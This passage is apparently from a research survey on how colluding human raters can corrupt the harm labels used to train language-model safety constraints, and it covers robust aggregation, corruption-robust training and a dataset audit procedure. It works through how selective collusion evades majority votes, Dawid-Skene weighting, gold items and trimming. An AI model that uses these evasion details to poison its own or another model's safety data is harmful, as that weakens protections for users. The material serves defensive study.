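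If corruption means giving a dishonest answer to the question asked, the newcomers have done nothing wrong. Their defenders could add that the pool of raters was never neutral. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not learn society's preferences. The defenders could also argue that people who care about fraud have as good a claim to the job as anyone else.

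Honest labels can still mislead. A developer who hires ten people to learn what the public thinks will get a distorted answer if two of them came from the same campaign. Honesty is also hard to define. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often form preferences on the spot from contextual cues, so a rater who has just read a campaign's guide may sincerely give a label that they would not have given the day before. The developer's own guidelines and worked examples can have the same effect.

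Disclosure would solve part of this problem, because a developer who knows that two raters in the fraud category belong to the same campaign can move one to another category or hire more people. A hidden campaign takes away that choice, which makes it manipulative even if every label is sincere. But if raters had to disclose their views in general, a developer could screen out people whose views were inconvenient, including members of the minorities whose judgement it most needs. A narrower rule could require raters to disclose any organised effort to influence their labels without having to disclose their opinions.

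The employer's instructions matter too, because raters have different roles, as Coyne distinguishes. Someone who agreed to apply a written policy has no authority to substitute a stricter one, however sincere they are. Anthropic's 2022 project left the meaning of "harmful" to the workers, so a rater there who followed personal convictions was doing the job. Instructions can also be wrong, and a rater told to mark fraud advice as harmless may have good reason to disobey. But they can object openly or decline the task. If they secretly enter different labels, the developer cannot distinguish them from a saboteur.

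## Robust ways to combine ratings, and where they fail

A developer who cannot tell a saboteur from a rater with strong convictions can still combine ratings in a way that limits the influence of a few raters. Statisticians have studied such methods, called robust statistics, for decades. These methods work well when a few extreme values are mixed with many good ones. Harm labels are harder to handle because most are yes-or-no answers on which honest people often disagree.

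### The breakdown point

A rule's breakdown point is the share of corrupted data at which someone can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Suppose ten raters score how harmful a response is, and their honest scores are 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. Two of the raters who would have given a 7 report false scores instead.

| Rule | All honest | Two report 0 | Two report −1,000 | False scores that break the rule |
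|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 5.6 | −194.4 | 1 of 10 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one score at each end | 7 | 5.9 | −119.1 | 2 of 10 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two scores at each end | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Median | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 of 10 |

The −1,000 column assumes a scale with no lower limit. On a scale from 0 to 10, the damage is smaller but can still matter. If a score of 6 or more counts as harmful, two false zeros cause this response to be classified as harmless under the mean and the lighter trimming. No sensible rule can have a breakdown point higher than the median's one half, because once most of the scores are false, the honest ones look like the errors.

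A rule for combining ratings can give a wrong estimate long before enough raters are manipulated to make it break down. If a fifth of a large pool always reports 0, the median falls to the 37.5th percentile of the honest raters' scores. This drop is small when the honest raters nearly agree but large when they don't.

### What a majority vote can and cannot do

For yes-or-no labels, the median is the majority vote. With two colluders for every eight honest raters, as in the fraud example, a majority vote of a large pool lets through the same responses as the cost model did, those that between 50% and 62.5% of honest raters labeled "harmful". The median protects against extreme values, but an attacker doesn't need them to tip a close vote.

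Developers also rarely ask a large pool. Suppose three raters drawn at random from the ten label each item, and each honest rater would call a certain item harmful with probability 0.7. If all three are honest, the chance that at least two of them do so is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

There are 120 ways to draw three raters from ten. If one of the three is a colluder, the majority is "harmful" only when both honest raters choose "harmful", which happens with probability 0.7², or 0.49. If two are colluders, the majority is always "harmless".

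| Colluders among the three | Chance of this draw | Chance of a "harmful" majority | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56/120 | 78.4% | 36.6% |
| One | 56/120 | 49% | 22.9% |
| Two | 8/120 | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to about 59%, compared with 78% in a clean pool. A cost model fitted to these majority labels would give the item a cost of 0.38 instead of 1.29. If the developer had kept every individual label, the cost would have fallen from 0.85 to 0.24. That drop is smaller, but it leaves the cost closer to the threshold.

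More raters would help with this item, because 56% of the pool's votes on it are "harmful". A majority vote among hundreds of people in the same proportions would almost always be correct. But for an item that honest raters call harmful 60% of the time, only 48% of the pool's votes are "harmful". A majority vote of three raters then picks "harmful" 47% of the time, and a majority vote of a very large number of raters almost never does.

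### Learning how reliable each rater is

A majority vote counts every rater equally. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's reliability from the labels alone, and many later methods build on it. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes the model behind it. In this model, every item has a true label, and every rater has a fixed probability of giving each answer for each true label. Given the true label, the raters' errors are independent.

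The method starts by giving each item a provisional label, usually the majority vote. It then calculates how often each rater answers "harmful" on the provisionally harmful items and on the provisionally safe ones. With those rates, it works out new odds that each item is harmful:

odds = (harmful items ÷ safe items overall) × (one factor for each rater's answer)

Each rater's answer multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by a factor equal to the rate at which that rater gives that answer on harmful items divided by the rate on safe ones. The method uses the new odds to produce better labels, uses those labels to produce better estimates of the raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

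Suppose one careful rater answers "harmful" on 90% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, while three careless raters each answer "harmful" on 60% of harmful items and 40% of harmless ones. On one item, the careful rater answers "harmful" and the other three answer "harmless". If harmful and harmless items are equally common, the odds are 9 × (0.4/0.6)³, or about 2.7 to 1, that the item is harmful. A majority vote would label it harmless.

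The method also handles the two colluders well. A rater who always answers "harmless" does so equally often on harmful and safe items, so their factor is 1 and their answers change nothing. With enough labels on shared items, the developer would get almost the same result as with a clean pool.

Colluders who lie selectively are much harder to handle. Suppose five people label 100 fraud items and three of them collude. The colluders give the same false answer on 20 items and the correct answer on the other 80. The two honest raters make independent mistakes on 20% of items, so all five raters are right 80% of the time. But the three colluders always form the majority, so their answers become the provisional labels. The method estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of the honest raters at 68% (80% of 80 items plus 20% of 20). Further rounds don't correct this, because the method now gives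 the most weight to the colluders, who always agree with one another.

Traganitis and Giannakis found something very similar in simulations with 60 raters, 5,000 items and three possible labels. Their colluders gave identical wrong answers on half of the items and correct answers on the rest. As colluders were added, the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method fell quickly to 50%, presumably because it had adopted the colluders' answers on every item. Majority voting did better until colluders made up half of the pool. When the colluders also made ordinary mistakes on the other items, Dawid and Skene's method stayed accurate until they were about 20% of raters, then became the least accurate method tested.

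Other simulations found problems at similar shares of malicious raters. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) mixed 40 ordinary workers and five experts with up to 40 saboteurs. A vote weighted by estimated reliability became less accurate than an unweighted one when saboteurs made up about 30% of the pool. Two probabilistic methods stayed accurate until the share reached about 35%, but their results varied much more from run to run. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added malicious workers until they supplied half of all labels. A vote that corrected for who answers which tasks resisted them better than a simple vote did, especially when they colluded. But the simulated colluders answered every task, and real colluders could avoid doing that.

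All of these are shares of the whole pool. In a category with eight honest raters, four colluding accounts are already a third.

A rater can also be honest on most topics. Suppose a rater labels 2,000 items, 200 of them about fraud, and is normally wrong 10% of the time. This rater calls every fraud item harmless, although half of them are harmful. Their overall error rate rises only to 14%. If the developer uses one accuracy figure per rater, each of this rater's fraud labels still changes the odds that an item is harmless by a factor of about 6, compared with 9 for an honest rater. These labels should not change the odds at all, because the rater gives the same label to every fraud item.

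Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, call this the "Jekyll & Hyde" problem. They prove that a learner relying on the mean or median of its raters keeps making serious mistakes in situations where false ratings outweigh true ones, even if it does well in others. Their method keeps a separate trust score for each rater in each kind of situation, and updates the scores by occasionally checking an answer against a known truth. They report that it recovered the truth even when 80% of the raters were hostile.

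### A few trusted ratings

When honest raters are in the minority, no method can always tell them from the others without some outside check. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) argues that the attackers can then create a second crowd that behaves exactly like the honest one, but with the items shuffled. Each crowd agrees among itself and makes a realistic number of mistakes, so nobody can tell from the ratings which crowd is honest.

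A manager can break the tie by personally rating a few items. Reliable raters roughly agree on how items rank, so if they make up a share α of the pool, they form a cluster of that size. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. If a quarter of the raters are reliable, the manager has at most four clusters to choose from and can pick the one that best matches their own ratings.

Two raters may have rated no items in common, so the algorithm fills in the missing ratings. It does this by assuming that the complete table has a simple structure, since many of its rows should be nearly identical. It also fixes how many items each rater can count as good. Otherwise, a spammer who rated half of the items highly would have more influence than an honest rater who approved of only a tenth.

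The goal is to select the best share β of the items, with an average quality at most ε below that of the true best set. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it is enough to have

ratings per worker: 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings by the manager: 1 / (β × ε²)

Neither number grows with the size of the crowd, as long as there are about as many items as raters. The fraction of honest raters, α, barely affects the manager's share of the work, but halving it multiplies the ratings per worker by eight.

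With β at one half, ε at 0.1 and half of the raters honest, the formulas give 160,000 ratings per worker and 200 for the manager. If only a quarter are honest, the number per worker rises to 1,280,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so none of these numbers is a usable estimate, but the bound for workers is clearly impractical for a category with 2,000 items. Steinhardt and colleagues think that bound could probably be improved, while the manager's is close to the minimum.

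Even more ratings are needed when the honest raters are mediocre. If they match the manager's yes-or-no judgement only 60% of the time, the error bound is three times as large as with perfect raters. The number of ratings needed grows with the fourth power of the accuracy required, so restoring the original bound takes 81 times as many.

Traganitis and Giannakis reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They calculate how often each pair of raters agrees and use those rates to sort the raters into two groups. For yes-or-no labels, this requires at least five honest raters. The agreement rates don't reveal which group is honest, so the developer must either assume that the larger one is or know one rater to be trustworthy. In their simulations, a single trusted rater kept accuracy high for most shares of colluders, including some above one half. But when colluders imitated ordinary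 mistakes and lied on only a few items, the method put all the raters in one group and failed to detect the collusion. An attack on one narrow kind of answer about fraud might follow this pattern.

### Training on preferences that may be corrupt

Many developers don't combine the ratings on each item before training. They train the reward model on every comparison, and the training averages the ratings. Researchers have therefore also developed training methods that protect against manipulated ratings.

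The simplest approach corrects the loss for a known rate of random flips. Training counts each comparison mostly as labelled and subtracts a small amount for the opposite label. If q is the observed share choosing A and e is the flip rate, the corrected share is

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 70% of honest raters prefer A and 10% of labels flip at random, the observed share of labels favoring A is 66%, and the formula restores it to 70%.

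The correction can make the result less accurate when colluders all lie in the same direction. In the fraud example, the two colluders reduced a "harmful" share of 60% to 48%. The false labels are 0.04% of the whole dataset, and correcting for that flip rate leaves the 48% almost unchanged. Correcting for the local rate of 20% lowers it to 46.7%. The formula assumes that random errors have pulled the result towards an even split, so it pushes every result away from 50%, including one that is already on the wrong side. Dividing 48% by 0.8 would restore the original 60%, but the developer would have to know which answer the colluders favoured.

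*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* presents R³M, a method that treats corrupted labels as sparse outliers instead of assuming a uniform rate of flips. Each comparison gets its own adjustable error term, and a penalty keeps most of these terms at zero. This suits isolated mistakes, but the reward model could learn a block of consistent false labels about fraud as an ordinary pattern and leave the error terms unused.

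Filtering methods try to remove bad comparisons. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models screen each other's training data. With 40% noise, the method raised scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points. Such a filter works best when the two models make different mistakes. If the noise is random, then even at 40%, most comparisons are still labeled correctly on any question where raters would otherwise agree. Colluders who control 20% of a category and always lie the same way could mislead both models, so the 40% result doesn't show that the filter would stop them.

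In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) designed a version of DPO that estimates both how many labels are wrong and which ones. It accurately identified the mislabelled examples in datasets with known errors. It also found substantial noise in HH-RLHF, and removing the suspect labels improved models trained by several methods. The method is cheap because it needs no trusted labels, but it therefore relies on the rest of the dataset to determine which labels are wrong.

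The strongest guarantees cover any kind of corruption. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can inspect the data and then change a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including the responses themselves. The developer must know ε or an upper limit for it. The method fits a reward model, drops the share ε of comparisons that are least likely under that model, refits it to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. For less favourable data, it also keeps a set of plausible reward models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

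The method's performance depends on coverage, meaning how thoroughly the comparisons represent the different kinds of answer. If they cover every kind well, the loss in performance grows roughly in proportion to ε. Under two weaker conditions, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε. At 1% corruption, ε and these two roots are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by other factors that can be large. The theory assumes that rewards depend linearly on known features. Mandal and colleagues tested the method only in preliminary simulations on a grid world, a toy environment, and describe language models as an interesting but challenging next step.

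These methods also assume that most of the data is sound. Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast this with strategic rating, where every rater may have a reason to misreport.

### How a guarantee can miss a category

A training method can be proven to withstand 1% corruption and still fail on a small category. In the fraud example's dataset of 1,000,000 labels, 1% is 10,000 labels, and the fraud category has only 2,000. An attacker could change every fraud label and 8,000 others without exceeding the limit. The proof would still hold, because it guarantees only that the model will do nearly as well as possible on average, and fraud may barely affect the average. Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the average, so a selected set that is at most 0.1 worse on average could be entirely wrong about a category that makes up 1% of it.

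Mandal and colleagues' first theorem applies only if the comparisons cover every feature well enough. It measures coverage by a number ξ, which is low if the comparisons say little about some feature. Suppose one feature records how much a response helps with fraud, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two responses differ on it in only 0.2% of comparisons. Then ξ is at most 0.002. The theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε, so it covers corruption of at most 0.04%, which is exactly the two colluders' share of the data. Even then, the bound on the reward model's error is proportional to ε/ξ. That ratio is at least 20%, the colluders' share of the fraud labels, so a guarantee stated for the whole dataset still weakens when corruption is concentrated in a few comparisons.

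Trimming has a related weakness. A method set to drop 0.04% of the labels drops the 400 least likely ones, wherever they occur in the data. If raters carelessly mislabel even 1% of plainly harmless items, such as cooking questions, they make about 10,000 errors, far more than the method will drop. The false fraud labels stand out much less than these errors, because they concern responses on which honest people disagree.

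A developer could run the robust method on each category separately, so that the permitted corruption is a share of that category. This makes the guarantee meaningful but much harder to obtain. With 20% of the fraud labels corrupt, the theorem requires a ξ of at least 1. Because Mandal and colleagues cap the total size of a response's features, ξ can be that large only if responses are described by four features or fewer. Looser methods may work well in practice, but this proof does not cover them.

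### Dissent that looks like an attack

In a hypothetical example, ten raters score how harmful it is for a model to use a slang term. Eight give scores of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the other two both give 9. The mean is 4.2, the median is 3, and a trimmed mean that drops the two lowest and two highest scores is 3.3.

The two high scores may come from members of the group that the term insults, or from two accounts whose owner wants the model to refuse harmless requests. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the numbers must give the same result. If such a rule blocks the attack, it also removes the sincere raters' influence.

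More sophisticated rules can be even worse for sincere dissenters. If the two raters disagree with the majority on more than half of such items, Dawid and Skene's method may estimate that they are usually wrong and invert their answers, so that each "harmful" from them counts as evidence that the term is harmless. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (ICML 2026) estimates each rater's reliability and prioritizes labels with high consensus. This is sensible if disagreement comes from carelessness, but the model would learn least about the questions on which communities differ.

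Ghasemi and Crowley prove that trusting a liar is worse than distrusting an honest rater, because trusting a liar leaves a permanent error in the estimate. Distrusting an honest rater only slows learning, since other honest raters eventually supply the same information. This holds because all honest raters in their model report on a single truth. When a minority sincerely judges harm differently from everyone else, nobody else supplies its information, so distrusting the minority also leaves a permanent error.

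Trusted ratings solve the problem only if the right person provides them. A manager can check labels against a written policy that defines harm. But if the developer wants to learn what a community finds harmful, a manager from outside that community could pick the wrong cluster without realizing it.

Better evidence would come from raters the suspected attacker could not have chosen. The developer could recruit ten more members of the affected group at random and ask them about the same term. If most of the group finds it harmful, most of the new raters should too. If the original scores came from one person with two accounts, the new raters will probably disagree with those scores. This check takes time and money, and a small group may have few people left to ask. It also fails if the attacker controls the recruitment channel, but the developer doesn't have to decide in advance that unusual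 answers are wrong.

### What honest disagreement is worth

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured what a model loses when its developer removes disagreement among raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five answers on several qualities, including toxicity. An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs, and they disagreed on about 85% of the pairs.

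The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models on each version. GPT-4o mini, which had 85% agreement with human experts, scored the results. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with no training, so more negative numbers are better.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
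| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

The rules that a false rating can shift most easily gave the best results. Averaging reduced toxicity about 45% more than majority voting did, and majority voting was hardly better than using one person's answer. Reducing the five-point scale to two points also weakened the effect, from −0.242 to −0.198. Majority voting seems to lose useful information when it discards a minority's "strongly agree" ratings.

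The result for full agreement is harder to interpret because only about 15% of the pairs qualified, which left those models with far less data to learn from. The comparison between keeping every rating and majority voting has a similar problem, because keeping every rating gave the models more examples. The amount of data is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and voting, because both rules aim to produce one label per pair.

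The choice of raters also mattered, though less than the rule for combining their ratings. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was more than twice that gap. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal, so no group should be treated as having a single view. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that safety labels contradict one another and that existing ways of combining them do not resolve this. Those methods also erase differences that appear only in combinations of characteristics, such as gender and ethnicity together.

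As far as anyone knows, no rater in Ali and colleagues' study was trying to corrupt the model. The experiment therefore shows the drawbacks of robust rules when raters are honest, but not how much those rules would help under attack. A developer who expects few attackers has good reason to keep all the ratings, but the choice is much less clear in a category with ten raters, two of whom might be colluding.

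### Robust training for the worst-off

This trade-off is sharpest under a max-min objective. The closest theoretical result comes from Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. Instead of the worst-off group of people, they consider the worst share t of a system's outcomes and try to make the average within that share as good as possible. Their bound on the total shortfall over K rounds, leaving out smaller terms and logarithmic factors, is proportional to

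(d/κ) × √(K/t) + d × C / (κ × t)

Here d is the number of features, κ depends on the formula that links rewards to choices, and C measures the amount of corruption. If the objective changes from all outcomes to the worst 5%, the first part, which comes from ordinary sampling error, grows by a factor of about 4.5, while the part caused by corruption grows by a factor of 20. The influence of a label from a 5% minority also grows by a factor of 20 when max-min training gives that minority all the weight. Ni and Lai prove only an upper limit, so the real damage may be smaller.

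One defence gives less weight to comparisons where the estimated reward is still uncertain, so that a few false labels on an unfamiliar question cannot move the estimate far. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the same method consistently had a smaller shortfall with these weights than without them. But the weights could also discount comparisons from a small group of people, which may be uncertain because few people like them have supplied any.

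A developer could also discard the most extreme examples before looking for the people the model serves worst. If the developer drops the 1% of the data that the model fits worst, and all of it comes from a 5% minority, the minority loses a fifth of its data. This removes the attack if those examples are false, but if they are sincere, it removes data from the people the model serves worst, and the measured results improve only because that data is missing.

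It seems better to apply the robust rule within each group and then compare the groups. A median among ten members of a minority can withstand four false scores, and the majority's scores don't affect it, so the group's shared dissent is preserved. The protection still depends on the group's size. With three members, the median can withstand one false score, but two colluders can set it to any value. This approach also doesn't help someone who sincerely disagrees with the rest of their own group, since the group's median ignores them just as a median of the whole pool would have ignored the group.

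## How to audit a dataset that defines a constraint

A robust rule limits the effect of false labels but doesn't show whether the dataset contains any. An audit is meant to check for them. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most expensive, so early results can guide spending on later steps.

| Step | What goes in | What the auditor computes | What would raise concern |
|---|---|---|---|
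| Records | Rater, item, label, time and instructions for each label | Share of labels with a complete record | Missing rater codes, or labels that changed after submission |
| Concentration | Label counts by rater within each category | Top raters' share and effective number of raters | One or two accounts supply a fifth of a category |
| Gold items and relabelling | Items with trusted answers, and a sample of old labels | Errors by rater, category and direction | One rater's errors all point the same way |
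| Agreement | Items that several people labelled | Agreement within and between groups | A few accounts agree with one another far more than with anyone else |
| Leaving raters out | The dataset without one rater or subgroup | Change in the cost of borderline responses | Responses cross the line when one person's labels go |
| Influence | Labels, the trained cost or reward model, and a trusted set | Estimated effect of each label | The most damaging labels come from a few people |
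| Boundary test | The finished language model and a new panel | Where the model refuses and where the panel would | A gap in one category but not in similar ones |

### Records

The basic record has one row per label, showing the item, the label, the time, a code for the rater and the version of the instructions in force. Without the version, an auditor could mistake a rater who correctly followed the March instructions for one who broke the June instructions. The record should also show which firm supplied the rater and whether the rater chose the item. Because a platform could change labels after submission, the auditor needs the original labels to compare with those used in training.

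Published datasets often lack much of this. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined the documentation of 16 resources for evaluating language models and found that information about annotators was among the less consistently documented items. A documentation standard may not fill the gap. The schema in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) has a field for who did the labelling, but an option such as "Multiple Human Non-Experts" would be the same entry for ten raters as for ten thousand. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing each annotator's preferences separately, which would let outsiders run several of the later checks.

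### Concentration

The auditor next counts how many labels each rater supplied in each category. If rater 1 supplied a share s₁ of them, rater 2 a share s₂, and so on, the effective number of raters is

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Ten raters with equal shares give a value of 10, and the value falls as the shares become more uneven. The table shows three ways ten people could have supplied 2,000 fraud labels.

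| Labels per rater | Top two raters' share | Effective number of raters | Raters needed to control 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 each | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Two with 600, eight with 100 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| One with 1,100, nine with 100 | 60% | 3.1 | 1 |

The top two raters' share is the same in the last two rows, but the effective number shows that the last category depends much more on one person. The final column is the easiest to connect to damage because, in the earlier example, a 20% share was enough to move a whole band of fraud responses across the line.

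In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project, a small group made most of the attempts, so the effective number of workers was at most about 77 out of 324. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset with a flatter distribution. It came from 3,603 raters in five countries, and the median rater completed 26 conversations while the busiest completed 249. But a dataset with many raters overall can still have few in some categories, so the auditor has to repeat the calculation for each harm category in each language.

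### Gold items and blind relabelling

A developer can check raters by mixing gold items, which have trusted answers, into their ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these items need nearly certain answers and must look like the rest of the work. They used a reward model to find comparisons with a clear winner, then tested these on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Raters' accuracy on these comparisons was a better guide to the quality of their other work than their compliance with planted instructions such as "Please select the first option".

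Liu and colleagues suggest using a few dozen to a hundred gold items. Adding more helps less than one would expect from ordinary statistics, because raters who want to save effort will do just enough to pass. In Liu and colleagues' model, the variance in whether a rater passes shrinks with 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 25 items to 100 cuts it by a factor of only about 2.4.

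Gold items can catch careless raters. They would also catch the colluders who marked every fraud answer harmless, if some gold items were plainly harmful fraud answers. They would not catch someone who lies only about borderline answers, because an item on which honest people split 60 to 40 has no certain answer and so makes a poor gold item.

Blind relabelling checks the borderline items. Separately recruited raters label a sample without seeing the original labels. The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose an honest rater has a 60% chance of calling each of 50 fraud answers harmful. If a colluder marked all 50 harmless, a new honest rater would reverse about 30 of those labels, all to "harmful". The new rater would also reverse about 24 of an honest rater's labels, but about 12 in each direction.

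Honest raters can differ widely. Students produced the AIMS labels by relabelling prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers, and their labels matched the originals on only 72% of the prompts. The disagreements were concentrated among prompts written to mislead a model. Ferrao and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.55 among the students, which corresponds to agreeing on about 78% of prompts if safe and harmful labels were equally common. The students therefore disagreed with the original labels only slightly more often than with each other. Because the prompts were chosen for being difficult, the 28% disagreement is not an error rate for WildGuardMix as a whole.

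Relabelling can also reveal a problem with the question raters were asked. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by reading about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations that raters had preferred as the more harmless option. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful.

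The raters had no definition of harm and sometimes had only bad answers to choose from, so they had not necessarily made mistakes. A check on whether they picked the less harmful answer would have missed the problem. Chehbouni and colleagues also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. When they trained three older models on the dataset, the models' unnecessary refusals varied between demographic groups.

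### What removing inconsistent raters does

An auditor can check whether raters are consistent by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, so that every rater has at least 15 to 20 repeats. They estimate that this adds 5% to 10% to the cost. In one existing dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

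Removing inconsistent raters can move the limit that a dataset defines. The paper's abstract reports that filtering them out changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The appendix supports a smaller effect. The researchers studied inconsistency in two datasets, but the harm result comes only from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people each rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

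Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median level of inconsistency. They then repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from all the raters, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and removing the more consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half would shift the overall average by roughly half as much.

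An 11% change is still large for a step that looks like routine cleaning. Filtering out inconsistent raters would tighten the limit, because the consistent raters were stricter. Part of this effect may come from how the study measured inconsistency. It compared how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. A rater who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones on a theme will show more variation there than one who calls them all harmful. The researchers say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

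Consistency checks also offer little protection against sabotage. A colluder who follows a fixed plan will give the same false answer both times.

### Agreement within and between groups

Where several people labelled the same items, the auditor can compare agreement within each group with agreement between groups. Suppose a slang term insults one group, and 80% of raters in that group call it harmful, compared with 30% of other raters. Two randomly chosen raters from the insulted group will agree 68% of the time, two from outside it 58%, and one from each 38%. This pattern suggests that the groups judge the term differently. The auditor should look more closely at three accounts that agree with one another 95% of the time but with the rest of their own group only 40% of the time.

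Demographic groups are only a rough guide to how a person will rate. In Li and colleagues' data, raters' demographic and psychological traits, considered one by one, explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27%. An auditor should not treat raters as suspect merely because they rate differently from others of their age, sex or politics.

Agreement figures don't show what raters disagree about. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) infer each rater's unwritten policy from their labels. An AI model first marks which of 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", appear in each text. A simple statistical model for each rater then treats a text as safe unless it contains concepts that the rater tends to mark as unsafe. These models were over 80% accurate on labels from AI raters. The researchers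 also used them on human safety ratings to find misunderstood instructions, unclear policy wording and differences in priorities between demographic groups.

In a fraud category, such models might show that eight raters react to forged documents and two do not. The auditor would then know which labels to recheck, but not why the two raters differ. They might have been manipulated, but they could also have misread the same sentence in the guidelines.

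### Raters who change together

Labels can also become correlated because raters share working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for this. They suspect that long exposure to distressing material changes what raters prefer, perhaps making them favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. An auditor with timestamps and rater codes would check whether labels drift during a session, change after a run of disturbing items, or shift across many raters at once when a policy changes.

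The proposal includes a formula from survey statistics. If raters work in groups of n, and the correlation between labels within a group is ρ, the number of independent raters is the total divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about 48. The correlation is assumed, since nobody has measured it for this kind of work. This figure differs from the effective number in the concentration step, which measures how evenly people share the labels, assuming their judgements are independent.

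Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the framework on data. Their paper, dated September 30, 2026, sets out a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study comparing three versions of a public language model on 200 prompts. The pilot would show whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether raters' conditions caused any difference. Tired colleagues on the same shift could look like colluders, so the idea still gives an auditor looking for manipulation an innocent explanation to rule out.

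### Leaving out a rater or a subgroup

The most direct way to measure a rater's effect on a constraint is to retrain without their labels and compare the results. The auditor can usually retrain only the cost model, which takes much less compute than retraining the language model, and compare its scores with the original cost model's on a fixed set of borderline responses.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all 2,000 labels in the earlier example with two colluders are for fraud responses that honest raters would call harmful 60% of the time.

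| Labels removed | Share marked "harmful" | Fitted cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | −0.08 |
| One honest rater's | 46.7% | −0.13 |
| One colluder's | 53.3% | 0.13 |
| Both colluders' | 60% | 0.41 |

Removing either colluder moves the responses back across the threshold. The auditor also needs to know how much the cost changes by chance. Removing 200 labels at random would typically change it by about 0.015, whereas removing one colluder's 200 labels changes it by 0.21. A neural network's results also vary between training runs, so each comparison needs several runs.

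Removing raters one at a time can miss collusion among several. With three colluders, the cost is −0.32, and removing any one of them raises it only to −0.13. The responses are still classed as safe, so no single rater seems to decide the outcome. The auditor should therefore also remove groups of raters who share a supplier, a sign-up date or an unusual pattern of answers.

A large shift does not prove wrongdoing. If a developer gives a minority its own objective, removing that minority's raters should change the model. If it doesn't, the objective probably isn't protecting the minority. The test shows whose labels affect the model most, and so which ones to relabel first.

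### Influence functions

Retraining for every rater and every possible group soon becomes too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let f be any number calculated from the trained model, such as the cost of a borderline fraud answer. The influence of label i on f is

−(gradient of f)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on label i)

The gradients describe how f and the loss on that label change as the model's parameters change. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves, and so how tightly the data as a whole determine the parameters. If the dataset has N labels, removing some of them changes f by roughly −1/N times the sum of their influences.

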